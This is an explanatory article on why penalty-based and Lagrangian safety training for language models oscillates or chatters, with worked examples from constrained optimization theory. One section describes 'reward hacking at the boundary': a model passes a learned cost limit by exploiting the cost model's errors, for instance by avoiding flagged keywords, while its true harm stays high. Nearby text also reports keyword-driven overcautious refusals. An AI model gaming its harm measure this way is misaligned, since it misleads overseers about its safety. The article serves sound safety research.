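# Why penalty-based safety training oscillates, and what constrained optimization theory suggests

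## Safety training as optimization under a limit

In safety training, developers teach an AI system to avoid harmful behavior. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, which scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The obvious way to add safety is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the system does harm. This often works, but the system can also swing between unsafe and overcautious behavior during training, move rapidly above and below the permitted level of harm, or drift toward harms the penalty does not cover. Mathematicians have long studied how to make one quantity as large as possible while keeping another under a limit. Their field, constrained optimization, explains part of what goes wrong and offers alternatives to the penalty.

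*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set out to improve Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Human raters judged 53% of the original model's responses to the paper's evaluation prompts harmful. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, one of the paper's examples, a complete and well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. Because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, the team looked for the most helpful model whose average harm stayed below a chosen limit.

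### The constrained problem

The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which a model or agent chooses its actions or responses, and it is the thing that training changes. The *reward* is a number for how well the policy does its task. The *cost* is a separate number for harm or rule-breaking. Write J_R(π) for the average reward that a policy earns, J_C(π) for its average cost, and d for the *cost limit*, the highest average cost the designer permits. The problem is then:

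maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies the limit. The *slack* of a feasible policy is d − J_C(π), how far J_C(π) is below the limit.

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, and usually cite a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman for it. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit. The cost of a whole policy is the expected sum of the costs along a run:

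J_C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policy and its environment, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs slightly less weight. J_R(π) has the same form, with r in place of c. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). For a robot, the cost might be 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle. For an assistant, each response is one run. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next fragment of text. In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost are both given at the end of the response.

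The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the usual reason for setting a limit on harm instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. If an agent loses 100 points for a collision, it may still collide whenever it expects to earn more than 100 points by doing so. A limit restricts the amount of harm directly.

### Where the reward and the cost come from

In a simulator, a programmer can write the cost down. Nobody can write down a formula for a harmful sentence, so developers of language models estimate it from human judgments. The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model R assigns each response a score, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability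 that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Dai and colleagues asked raters to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and used the harmlessness rankings to train a *cost model*. Rankings only establish which of two responses is more harmful, so the raters also labeled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. Training used these labels to set the zero point, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. The team ran the whole procedure three times, limiting the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. These limits are on the cost model's own scale and do not translate directly into a rate of harmful responses.

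The cost model also makes errors. On test data, its safe-or-unsafe labels matched the raters' 96% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the two later rounds. Training therefore keeps only an estimate of J_C under the limit, and the cost model perhaps misclassifies one response in seven.

RLHF normally also includes a *KL term*, which keeps the new model near its starting point. Training subtracts β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the objective, where π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning and β is a fixed weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason for the term: the reward model may be inaccurate, and a policy that strays far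 from familiar text has more opportunity to exploit its errors. The KL term does not limit harm, because if the starting model is often harmful, many models close to it are too.

### Four ways to train under a limit

**A fixed penalty.** The designer picks a weight w before training and leaves it alone:

maximize J_R(π) − w·J_C(π)

In a common variant the penalty applies only above the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use this rectified form:

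maximize J_R(π) − w·max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

**An adjusted multiplier.** Training changes the weight as it goes. The weight is now the *multiplier* λ, and methods that update policy and multiplier together are *Lagrangian methods*, after the function they use:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The policy moves to increase L. The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack, but never below zero, with a step size η:

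λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

Safe RLHF works this way, except that it updates the logarithm of λ.

**A barrier.** The designer adds a term that grows without bound as a feasible policy approaches the limit, usually a logarithm of the slack with a small weight μ:

maximize J_R(π) + μ·log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm does not exist for a policy at or over the limit, so the method needs a feasible policy to begin with.

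**A projected or restricted update.** Here the algorithm checks each change to the policy against the limit before making it. Bista gives a simplified form of the best-known example, constrained policy optimization. Write Δ for the proposed change to the policy's parameters, g for the direction in which reward rises fastest and b for the direction in which cost rises fastest. The update is then:

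maximize g·Δ subject to J_C(π_old) + b·Δ ≤ d and KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ δ

The second condition keeps the step small because the linear estimate of the cost is accurate only near the old policy. A related approach uses a filter to replace each action the policy proposes with the nearest action that passes a safety test.

### Three failures and their traces

Developers monitor training on a plot of average cost against the number of updates, with the limit drawn as a horizontal line. If there is a multiplier, they plot it as a second curve. Each of the three failures looks different on this plot.

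*Oscillation* means that the cost and the multiplier repeatedly swing above and below their final values over many updates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) show a clear case in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, using a simulated robot with a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier both rise and fall in long waves, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The multiplier therefore keeps rising while the cost falls toward the limit, and peaks only as the cost drops back through it. By then the penalty is far too strong, and the policy becomes overcautious until the multiplier has fallen. The lag occurs because the update rule adds up past violations.

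*Chattering* is rapid switching across the limit, caused by an abrupt change in the training signal there. With the rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues, for example, every update above the limit includes a push of strength w toward lower cost, while just below the limit only the reward affects the update. On the plot, chattering would look like a fine sawtooth close to the limit, crossing it every few updates. The penalty weight would show no slow wave and might not change at all. Ordinary sampling noise looks much the same, because a cost averaged over a small batch of responses jitters even if the policy doesn't change. Telling the two apart requires saving copies of the policy and measuring the cost of each on a larger sample.

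In *reward hacking at the boundary*, the model meets the measured limit by exploiting errors in the cost measure, while true harm exceeds the limit. This is the hardest of the three to see because the usual plot looks excellent, with reward rising and cost at or below the limit. Only a second harm curve from an independent source, such as fresh human ratings, would show the gap. Bista lists the equivalent symptom for ordinary RLHF, where measured reward rises while human preference falls.

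Training can exploit only some errors in the cost measure. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on a reply that declined to explain lock picking and suggested a locksmith. The model rated the reply unsafe, apparently because of the keywords. Errors of that kind make a policy overcautious. The same team reports that harmful responses can also pass undetected if they avoid the flagged words. Training can exploit this second kind of error because such responses earn reward at no measured cost.

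### A limit on the average and a limit on every response

The limit J_C(π) ≤ d applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give harmful responses. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts. The model's response to the first has cost −10, and its response to the second has cost 5. The average is −2.5, which is under a limit of 0, but the second response is harmful. They call it "safety compensation" when very safe responses offset unsafe ones.

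Dai and colleagues began with the stricter goal, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because standard reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the strict version. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formally describes options in between.

| Type of limit | Condition | What it still allows |
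|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected total cost ≤ d | Single runs far above d |
| Chance | Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ a set level | Rare violations, however severe |
| Certain, whole run | Total cost ≤ d with probability 1 | The whole budget spent in one step |
| Certain, every step | Cost of each step ≤ d with probability 1 | Only harms that the cost measure misses |

Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but penalizing each unsafe response, with no credit for safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

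Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, tried tightening the average limit and raising the penalty on a model that ranks search passages. Both adjustments mostly improved examples that were already easy, and the largest violations barely changed. Their method instead gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. In their safety experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average violation among the worst 5% of test cases was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.09 with a limit on each example. The model trained with per-example limits refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% on a helpfulness benchmark, while the other methods lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

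This is encouraging but not conclusive. Pandit and colleagues deliberately limit the average instead, arguing that a limit on every response makes training brittle because the worst violation dominates it. Hounie and colleagues themselves add a way to relax the limit for outliers. Enforcing the limit on every training example also doesn't guarantee that it will hold for every future prompt. Most work on oscillation concerns averages, so "the limit" below means a limit on the average unless otherwise stated.

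### Safe at the end and safe throughout

Stooke and colleagues distinguish finishing training with a feasible policy from keeping J_C(π) ≤ d for every policy along the way. A *feasibility-preserving method* aims at the second goal, which is stricter. The stricter goal matters for a robot that learns in the real world, because the robot can damage itself or its surroundings while it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects for execution meets the limit. The guarantee covers expected cost, so a single run can still exceed d.

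During training, most of a language model's responses go only to other programs, so violations matter less in themselves. Oscillation is still a problem because developers normally release the *last iterate*, the policy at the end of training. If the cost is still oscillating at that point, the released model may be unsafe, overcautious or about right, depending on when training stopped. Some guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only an average over all the policies from training, and Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging a large model's parameters is impractical.

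A developer can also check the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a statistical safety test on it. The method keeps the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit below a level the user sets. The test addresses the risk of stopping training at a bad moment or drawing an unrepresentative sample. However, it uses the same cost model as training, so it would not detect reward hacking at the boundary.

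The evidence comes from theory, simulation, language-model experiments and developers' reports, discussed separately in that order because each can show different things. Theory can explain why a cycle arises, but under assumptions that large neural networks often break. In simulated robotics, researchers can measure oscillation directly because the true cost function is known and repeating runs takes little compute. Experiments on language models add learned cost functions and their errors. Developers' reports cover the systems people use, but developers decide what to disclose. Barrier and projection methods come after these, again with theory before experiments.

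## Theory: why an adjustable penalty weight cycles

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, as in the robot run that Stooke and colleagues plotted. The large penalty then pushes the cost below the limit. Each update below the limit reduces the multiplier only a little, so it takes time for the penalty to become weaker than the incentive to earn reward, which is when the cost starts rising. The multiplier keeps falling until the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty is then too weak to stop the cost from rising past it.

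Optimization researchers call this kind of procedure *gradient descent-ascent*. It updates the policy π to increase the Lagrangian L(π, λ) and the multiplier λ to decrease it. The target is a saddle point, where L is at a maximum with respect to π and at a minimum with respect to λ.

### The oscillator equation

The mathematics dates from 1988, when Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks whose outputs had to satisfy an equation exactly. They treated the updates as infinitely small, which turns training into continuous motion. Write x for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the quantity to minimize (here the negative of the reward) and g(x) for the cost minus the limit. A dot means a rate of change over training time:

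ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

The constant α is the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. It comes from the version by Stooke and colleagues; Platt and Barr rescale g instead, with much the same effect. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives a single equation for x:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation also describes a weight on a spring moving through a fluid. The term αg∇g acts as the spring, pulling x back toward the limit with a force that grows with distance. The term Aẋ acts as friction, whose strength depends on A, the combined curvature of the objective and the cost. Ordinary gradient descent has no acceleration term, so it slows down as it approaches its target. The multiplier adds this term, which acts as inertia and can carry x past the limit.

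Platt and Barr prove convergence using the energy E = ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring. Its rate of change is −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the energy falls until the motion stops at a point that satisfies the constraint, provided x and λ stay bounded. They show that the method always converges when the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. In one of their test problems, decoding a noisy signal, the objective was linear and the method oscillated without damping.

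Platt and Barr's equation is for an equality constraint, g = 0. An inequality constraint, g ≤ 0, gives the same motion as long as the multiplier stays above zero.

### A worked example

Let the policy be a single number x, which is also its cost. The reward is −½a(x − 1)², highest at x = 1, and the limit is x ≤ 0.5. Take a = 0.2 and α = 0.25. The best feasible policy is x = 0.5, where the reward pulls x upward with strength a(1 − x) = 0.1, so the multiplier that exactly balances it is λ = 0.1.

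The cost has no curvature here, so the friction A is just a. Deviations from the solution change over time like e^(st), where

s² + as + α = 0, so s = −0.1 ± 0.49i

The imaginary part produces an oscillation with a period of 2π/0.49, or about 12.8 units of time, and the real part shrinks the swings by about 10% per unit.

Suppose training starts from the policy that is best without a limit, with x = 1 and λ = 0. The cost first reaches the limit at time 3.6. By then λ is 0.27, nearly three times the value needed to hold the cost there, so x keeps falling to 0.24 before climbing back to 0.64 at time 12.8. Each peak is 28% as far above the limit as the one before it, so this version eventually settles. The swings would disappear entirely only if a were at least 2√α = 1, five times its actual value.

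Real training takes steps of a finite size h. If both updates use the old values, they are:

x ← x + h·(a(1 − x) − λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + hα·(x − 0.5))

The product hα is the multiplier step size η from the usual update rule. Each update now multiplies the squared size of the swing by

1 − ha + h²α

The term −ha is the friction. The term h²α is an error from taking discrete steps. Each step follows a straight line where the path curves, so it lands slightly outside the path. With these numbers, the swings shrink if h is below 0.8, and shrink fastest per update at h = 0.4. At h = 1 the factor is 1.05, so the swings grow.

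Here is the case h = 1, starting close to the solution at x = 0.6 and λ = 0.1. The reward pulls upward by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the penalty pushes down by 0.1, so x moves to 0.58. The excess cost was 0.1, so λ rises by 0.25 × 0.1 to 0.125. The next update takes x to 0.539 and λ to 0.145. Every third update looks like this:

| Update | Cost x | Multiplier λ | Pull of the reward | Next change in x |
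|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.155 | 0.103 | −0.052 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 0.109 | 0.124 | +0.015 |
| 9 | 0.497 | 0.038 | 0.101 | +0.063 |
| 12 | 0.636 | 0.080 | 0.073 | −0.007 |

At updates 3 and 9 the cost is almost exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is far too high at one and far too low at the other. The peak grows from 0.1 above the limit to 0.136 above it by update 12. The growth eventually stops because the floor at zero keeps λ from going negative at update 34. After that, x oscillates between roughly 0.25 and 0.72 for as long as training continues, completing a cycle about every 13 updates.

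The order of the updates also matters. If the multiplier is updated first and the policy update uses its new value, the factor becomes 1 − ha. At h = 1 the factor is 0.8, so the system still oscillates at the same step size, but the swings now shrink.

### Why the average converges and the last policy does not

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods concern the average over training, and the run that never settles shows why. Each update adds hα(x − 0.5) to the multiplier. Leaving the floor at zero aside, T updates therefore give:

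average of (x − 0.5) = (λ_T − λ_0) / (hαT)

In that run λ never goes above 0.22, so after 1,000 updates the average cost is less than 0.001 above the limit, and the floor can only make it lower. Individual policies still reach a cost of 0.72, but the overcautious policies offset the unsafe ones in the average.

The contrast is sharpest when the reward is a straight line, so that a = 0 and there is no friction. The Lagrangian is then *bilinear* (linear in each variable separately), and in continuous time x and λ circle the solution forever. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that with finite steps, each update multiplies the deviation from the solution by 1 ± ihσ, where σ is the strength of the coupling between the two variables (√α in the running example). This factor has magnitude √(1 + h²σ²),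 which is greater than 1 for every step size h, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. The average of the iterates can still approach the solution if the steps are small enough to keep the spiral bounded over the whole run.

A good average across iterates doesn't help developers who release the last one, and averaging the parameters doesn't solve this. In the example, x is both the parameter and the cost, so averaging the parameter also averages the cost. In a neural network, the cost of the averaged parameters need not equal the average of the costs.

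One way to deploy a true average is to use a *mixture policy*, which keeps every policy from training and picks one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory. They also object that the limit holds only on average over the random choice, so the chosen policy may exceed it badly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add that a good average can hide the oscillation from anyone who looks only at the guarantee.

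### Remedies and their price

If the multiplier barely moves while the policy adjusts, there is no lag to cause an overshoot. *Two-timescale* proofs use this idea. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) starts from nested loops, in which the policy converges before each multiplier update, and then runs both updates at once with much smaller steps for the multiplier. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) adds an estimate of future reward that updates faster than the policy. Its proof treats the multiplier as constant while the policy converges, and assumes that every local minimum in which the policy might settle is feasible.

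In the running example, the swings disappear once α is at or below a²/4 = 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the original speed. At α = 0.01, a policy starting from x = 1 takes 39 units of time to come within 0.05 of the limit, and at α = 0.001 it takes about 450. The policy exceeds the limit the whole time. Stooke and colleagues object to these proofs on those grounds, since many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Ding and colleagues add that two-timescale methods are hard to tune, and that a guarantee about infinitely long training allows any amount of overshoot in a finite run.

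Making the objective curve more strongly damps the oscillations. The KL term in RLHF does this, as does an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. But a small amount of added curvature may not be enough. Li and colleagues built a toy problem with two possible responses, a 30% limit on the probability of the more rewarding one, and a KL weight of 0.05. The KL term makes the objective strongly concave over response probabilities, but at the step size they chose, the standard updates still oscillated and never converged.

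Designers can also add curvature on the multiplier's side by shrinking λ slightly at every update, so that old violations gradually drop out of the total. This leak introduces a small permanent error. If the multiplier in the running example follows λ̇ = α(x − 0.5 − 0.1λ), x settles at about 0.51, slightly over the limit, because λ now stays positive only if there is a steady violation. A designer can compensate by setting the limit a little lower than the one that matters.

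Platt and Barr damped the oscillation in their decoder by adding ½c·g² to the objective. The new term is zero when g = 0, so it increases the damping without moving the solution. Setting c = 0.2 was enough for both a 5-by-5 and a 20-by-20 version of the problem, and any value from 0.02 to 2 damped the oscillation. Optimization researchers call the combination of multiplier and quadratic term the *augmented Lagrangian*.

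In the running example, the friction becomes a + c. Setting c = 0.8 brings it to 1, exactly the amount that removes the oscillation. With h = 1, the step size that previously gave growing swings, x now goes from 0.600 to 0.500, 0.475, 0.475 and 0.481, and reaches 0.497 by the eighth update. The quadratic part of the penalty responds immediately to the current violation because it has no running total to build up or run down. But if c is too large, the policy step overshoots. At c = 2, x jumps from one side of the limit to the other at every update near the solution, about 8% further each time.

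**Optimistic updates.** These replace the current gradient with a forecast of the next one. For the multiplier, the forecast uses the latest change in the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·g_t + ω·(g_t − g_{t−1}))

If the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and the multiplier stops rising sooner. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this is the previous remedy in another form. For constraints that must hold exactly, the two methods produce identical sequences of policies when ω = c and the starting values match. For limits of the form g ≤ 0 the sequences differ, but near a solution both methods converge under the same conditions. (The title's "PI control" is part of the PID approach that Stooke and colleagues tested on robots.)

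The equivalence means that the drawbacks are similar too. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that oscillation near a solution disappears above some finite value of ω. That value depends on the curvature at the solution, which nobody knows in advance, and a very large ω makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. The equivalence also requires exactly one policy step per multiplier update. With several, the later steps minimize the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, which removes the added damping.

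All of these calculations use exact gradients, but reinforcement learning estimates them from samples. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, point out that with noisy gradients even optimistic methods can fail to converge on a simple bilinear problem. They restore convergence by adding a small quadratic term in each variable. A larger term speeds convergence and protects better against noise, but it moves the answer further from the correct one. With the best compromise, their error bound for the last iterate falls as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of updates, compared with T^(−1/2) for averages. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many updates for the last iterate and 4 times for the average.

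### Last-iterate proofs for constrained decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, the expected reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This linearity guarantees that a saddle point exists, provided that some policy keeps the expected cost strictly below its limit (the *Slater condition*). The guarantee holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, where the expected reward is not concave because early actions change which states come later.

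Ding and colleagues used it to prove the first convergence rates for the last policy when policy and multiplier move at the same speed. Their first method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a leak for the multiplier, and comes within ε of the best reward and of the limit after roughly 1/ε⁶ updates. For ε = 0.1 that is a million updates, before constants and logarithms. Their second method uses optimistic updates for both policy and multiplier. It is far faster, since its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but it requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. In a small simulation, the standard method oscillated and its last policy broke the limit, while both new methods ended within it. The method with the entropy bonus earned slightly less reward, as expected from the bias its added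 terms introduce.

By October 2026 the theory had improved considerably. Lu and colleagues drop the condition on starting states and reach ε in about 1/ε^3.5 updates, which is some 3,000 for ε = 0.1 by the same rough count. They also observe that the fast rate of Ding and colleagues depends on constants that may be unbounded, so the "constant factor per update" could be very close to 1 in practice.

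These theorems are about small or simple policies. Most cover *tabular* policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. The extensions by Ding and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues cover *log-linear* policies, which compute the probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The rate then holds only if the features are good enough to keep the approximation error to order ε⁸ in the earlier paper and ε⁴ in the later one. Lu and colleagues list a few results for more general policies, but these assume that moving in any direction in parameter space changes the policy's behavior by some minimum amount, which is not true of a large network with redundant parameters.

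### What neural networks take away

Convexity matters in these proofs because it keeps friction from turning negative. If the reward in the running example were 0.1x², which curves upward, the best x between 0 and 0.5 would still be 0.5, and the balancing multiplier would still be 0.1. But the friction would be −0.2, and the motion would spiral away from the solution however small the steps. Adding a quadratic term with c above 0.2 would make the solution stable again, and c = 1.2 would remove the oscillation.

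Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe the general version. In a non-convex problem, the Lagrangian can curve downward in some directions at a good solution, and ordinary gradient descent-ascent then cannot converge to that solution. Adding a large enough quadratic or optimistic term makes every solution that meets some standard regularity conditions reachable. This guarantee is local, so it applies if training gets close enough to a solution but does not ensure that it will.

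The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a common weaker substitute for convexity, requires the slope to be steep wherever the function is far from its minimum. This is enough for ordinary gradient descent to reach the minimum, but not for descent-ascent to converge. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a function that is strongly convex in one variable and satisfies the condition in the other, yet descent-ascent circles the saddle point forever from a whole region of starting points. Descent-ascent does converge if training starts near the saddle point, or if one variable moves much faster than the other. Mourrat's function is not a Lagrangian, which would be linear in the multiplier, so the example does not prove that safety training must cycle. It does rule out a general convergence theorem that would have covered many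 non-convex problems.

For language models, Li and colleagues prove that an optimistic method converges to the exact solution if training can set the probability of every response directly. For a model with parameters, they prove only that the method reaches a neighborhood of the solution, and the size of that neighborhood depends on the errors in each update.

Non-convex problems can also have a *duality gap*, meaning that solving the saddle-point problem does not fully solve the original one. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) cites work by Chamon and colleagues that found this gap is typically small for deep networks. For large models, then, the multiplier formulation probably represents the original problem well, and the difficulty is in solving it.

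Limits on every state or every response add another source of instability because each one needs its own multiplier. There are too many to store, so some methods train a second neural network to output them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why this makes the oscillation worse. When the network raises the penalty in a dangerous state, it also raises it in similar states that are safe, and as the policy moves elsewhere, the network can lose penalties that are still needed. They add the quadratic term and train the multiplier network to match calculated target values instead of updating its parameters directly by gradient ascent. They prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for the current penalties.

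## Theory: why fixed and switching penalties jump or settle in the wrong place

A multiplier overshoots because it adds up past violations. A penalty with a fixed weight keeps no running total, so it can't cycle for that reason. But depending on its shape, it can settle outside the limit, jump back and forth across it, or push the policy to one extreme or the other.

In the running example, the policy x is its own cost, the reward is −½a(x − 1)² with a = 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and the multiplier that balances the reward at the limit is λ* = 0.1. If the designer simply subtracts w·x from the reward, training settles where the two forces are equal:

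a(1 − x) = w, so x = 1 − 5w

A weight of 0.1 gives exactly 0.5, while 0.09 gives 0.55 and 0.11 gives 0.45. The designer therefore needs to know λ*, which is the slope of the reward at a solution nobody has found yet. How far a wrong guess moves x depends on the reward's curvature. If the reward had the same slope at the limit but a tenth of the curvature, a weight of 0.09 would give x = 1 and a weight of 0.11 would give x = 0.

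### A quadratic penalty settles outside the limit

One way to avoid guessing λ* is to penalize only the excess over the limit, for example by its square:

maximize −½a(x − 1)² − (c/2)·max(0, x − 0.5)²

The force of this penalty is c times the excess, so it is zero at the limit, but the reward still pulls upward there with strength 0.1. Training therefore settles above the limit, with an excess of 0.1/(a + c), which is small for large c but never zero.

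| Penalty strength c | Cost where training settles | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.020 |

The last column gives 2/(a + c), the step size above which each update overshoots by more than the error it corrects. Small steps also slow training below the limit, where only the reward acts. A policy at x = 0.4 reaches the limit in one update with h = 1 but needs 46 with h = 0.02.

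The designer could instead start the penalty early. With c = 1 and a penalty that begins at 0.4, training settles at exactly 0.5, but choosing 0.4 again requires knowing λ*. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this problem because its multiplier supplies the steady force of 0.1, so the quadratic term is needed only for damping.

### A kinked penalty is exact but chatters

Now let the penalty grow in proportion to the excess:

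maximize −½a(x − 1)² − ρ·max(0, x − 0.5)

The penalty has a kink at the limit, where its force jumps from 0 to ρ. If ρ is greater than 0.1, the reward is stronger just below the limit and the penalty is stronger just above it, so the best policy is exactly x = 0.5. Optimization researchers call such a penalty *exact*. It is useful because the designer needs only an upper bound on λ*. If the weight is too small, the policy still exceeds the limit, and ρ = 0.05 gives x = 0.75. The rectified penalty that Pandit and colleagues use for language models is of this type. They prove that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

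Exactness describes where the best policy lies, but training may never settle there. With ρ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update just below the limit raises x by about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while an update just above it changes x by 0.1 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.09. A policy at 0.501 drops to 0.411, climbs for nine updates to 0.509, and drops again. This repeated climb and drop, called chattering, keeps the cost between about 0.41 and 0.51, and roughly one update in ten leaves the policy over the limit.

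The penalty applies a force of 1 on about a tenth of updates and 0 on the rest, so its average force is about 0.1, the correct multiplier. The average must equal the multiplier because the upward and downward forces have to cancel if x neither rises nor falls in the long run. A kinked penalty produces this average through the fraction of updates spent over the limit, whereas a multiplier stores it as a number.

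With a larger ρ, violations are rarer but x drops further into overcaution. With ρ = 0.2, x moves about 0.01 in each direction and is over the limit half the time. Reducing the step size narrows the band in proportion but hardly changes the share of updates in violation. For a developer who releases the last iterate, chattering in this example is much milder than the multiplier's endless cycle between 0.25 and 0.72. The released policy would be at most 0.01 over the limit, and more likely somewhat overcautious.

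### Sliding modes

The word "chattering" comes from *sliding-mode control*, which Soviet engineers began to develop in the 1950s. The controller pushes a machine toward a chosen surface with a force that reverses direction whenever the machine crosses the surface. If the force reversed instantly, the machine would slide along the surface. Real controllers need time to switch, so the machine zigzags across it, and this zigzag is called chattering.

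In *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control*, Kamal, Diana and colleagues (2026) apply the method to optimization problems with constraints that must hold exactly. They treat the multiplier as the control signal and build it from two parts. One is the *equivalent control*, the value that would keep the cost where it is. The other is a term of constant size K that pushes the cost toward the limit and changes sign when the cost crosses it. In the running example, the equivalent control at the limit is 0.1, which is λ* again. They prove that the method satisfies the constraints after a finite time even if the objective is not convex. However, the formula for the equivalent control needs exact gradients, which aren't available in reinforcement learning.

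In their analysis, the size of the chattering is proportional to the step size times K. This matches the example, where the band is about 0.1 wide when the step size is 0.1 and ρ is 1. To remove the chattering, they replace the sudden change of sign with a ramp of width ε. This works if ε is at least the step size times K, but it leaves a permanent error of order ε. Suppose the penalty force in the example rises linearly from 0 at the limit to 1 at a cost of 0.6. Within that range it is the quadratic penalty with c = 10, so training settles at 0.510. Smoothing a kinked penalty makes it quadratic near the limit, which replaces the chattering with a small, steady violation.

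*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), which is about industrial controllers that switch between targets, warns that noisy measurements can make them chatter. Two standard remedies are a dead band, a margin the measurement must cross before the controller switches, and a dwell time, a minimum wait between switches. In safety training, a dead band as wide as the sampling noise in the measured cost would prevent false switches, but it would also tolerate real violations of the same size.

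### Alternating between reward and cost

Some training methods deliberately switch between improving the reward and reducing the cost. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) estimates the policy's cost before every update. If the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the update only improves the reward. Otherwise it only reduces the cost. The method has no multiplier to tune and can start from a policy that violates the limit. Xu and colleagues argue that it also responds faster, because it avoids the lag of a multiplier.

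The shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit both provably shrink as 1/√T over T updates. For policies that use function approximation, the violation bound for an earlier multiplier method shrinks only as T^(−1/4). The algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from those whose estimated cost was within the tolerance, and the guarantee applies to that policy rather than the last one.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) traces it to the mathematician Naum Shor and shows that it closely approximates training on a kinked penalty with a large ρ. The paper also argues informally that the method acts as if it chose cost-reducing steps at random with probability λ*/(1 + λ*). In the running example, that is 0.1/1.1, or one step in eleven. Direct calculation gives the same fraction, because x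 rises by about 0.01 per reward step and falls by 0.1 per cost step, so ten reward steps offset one cost step.

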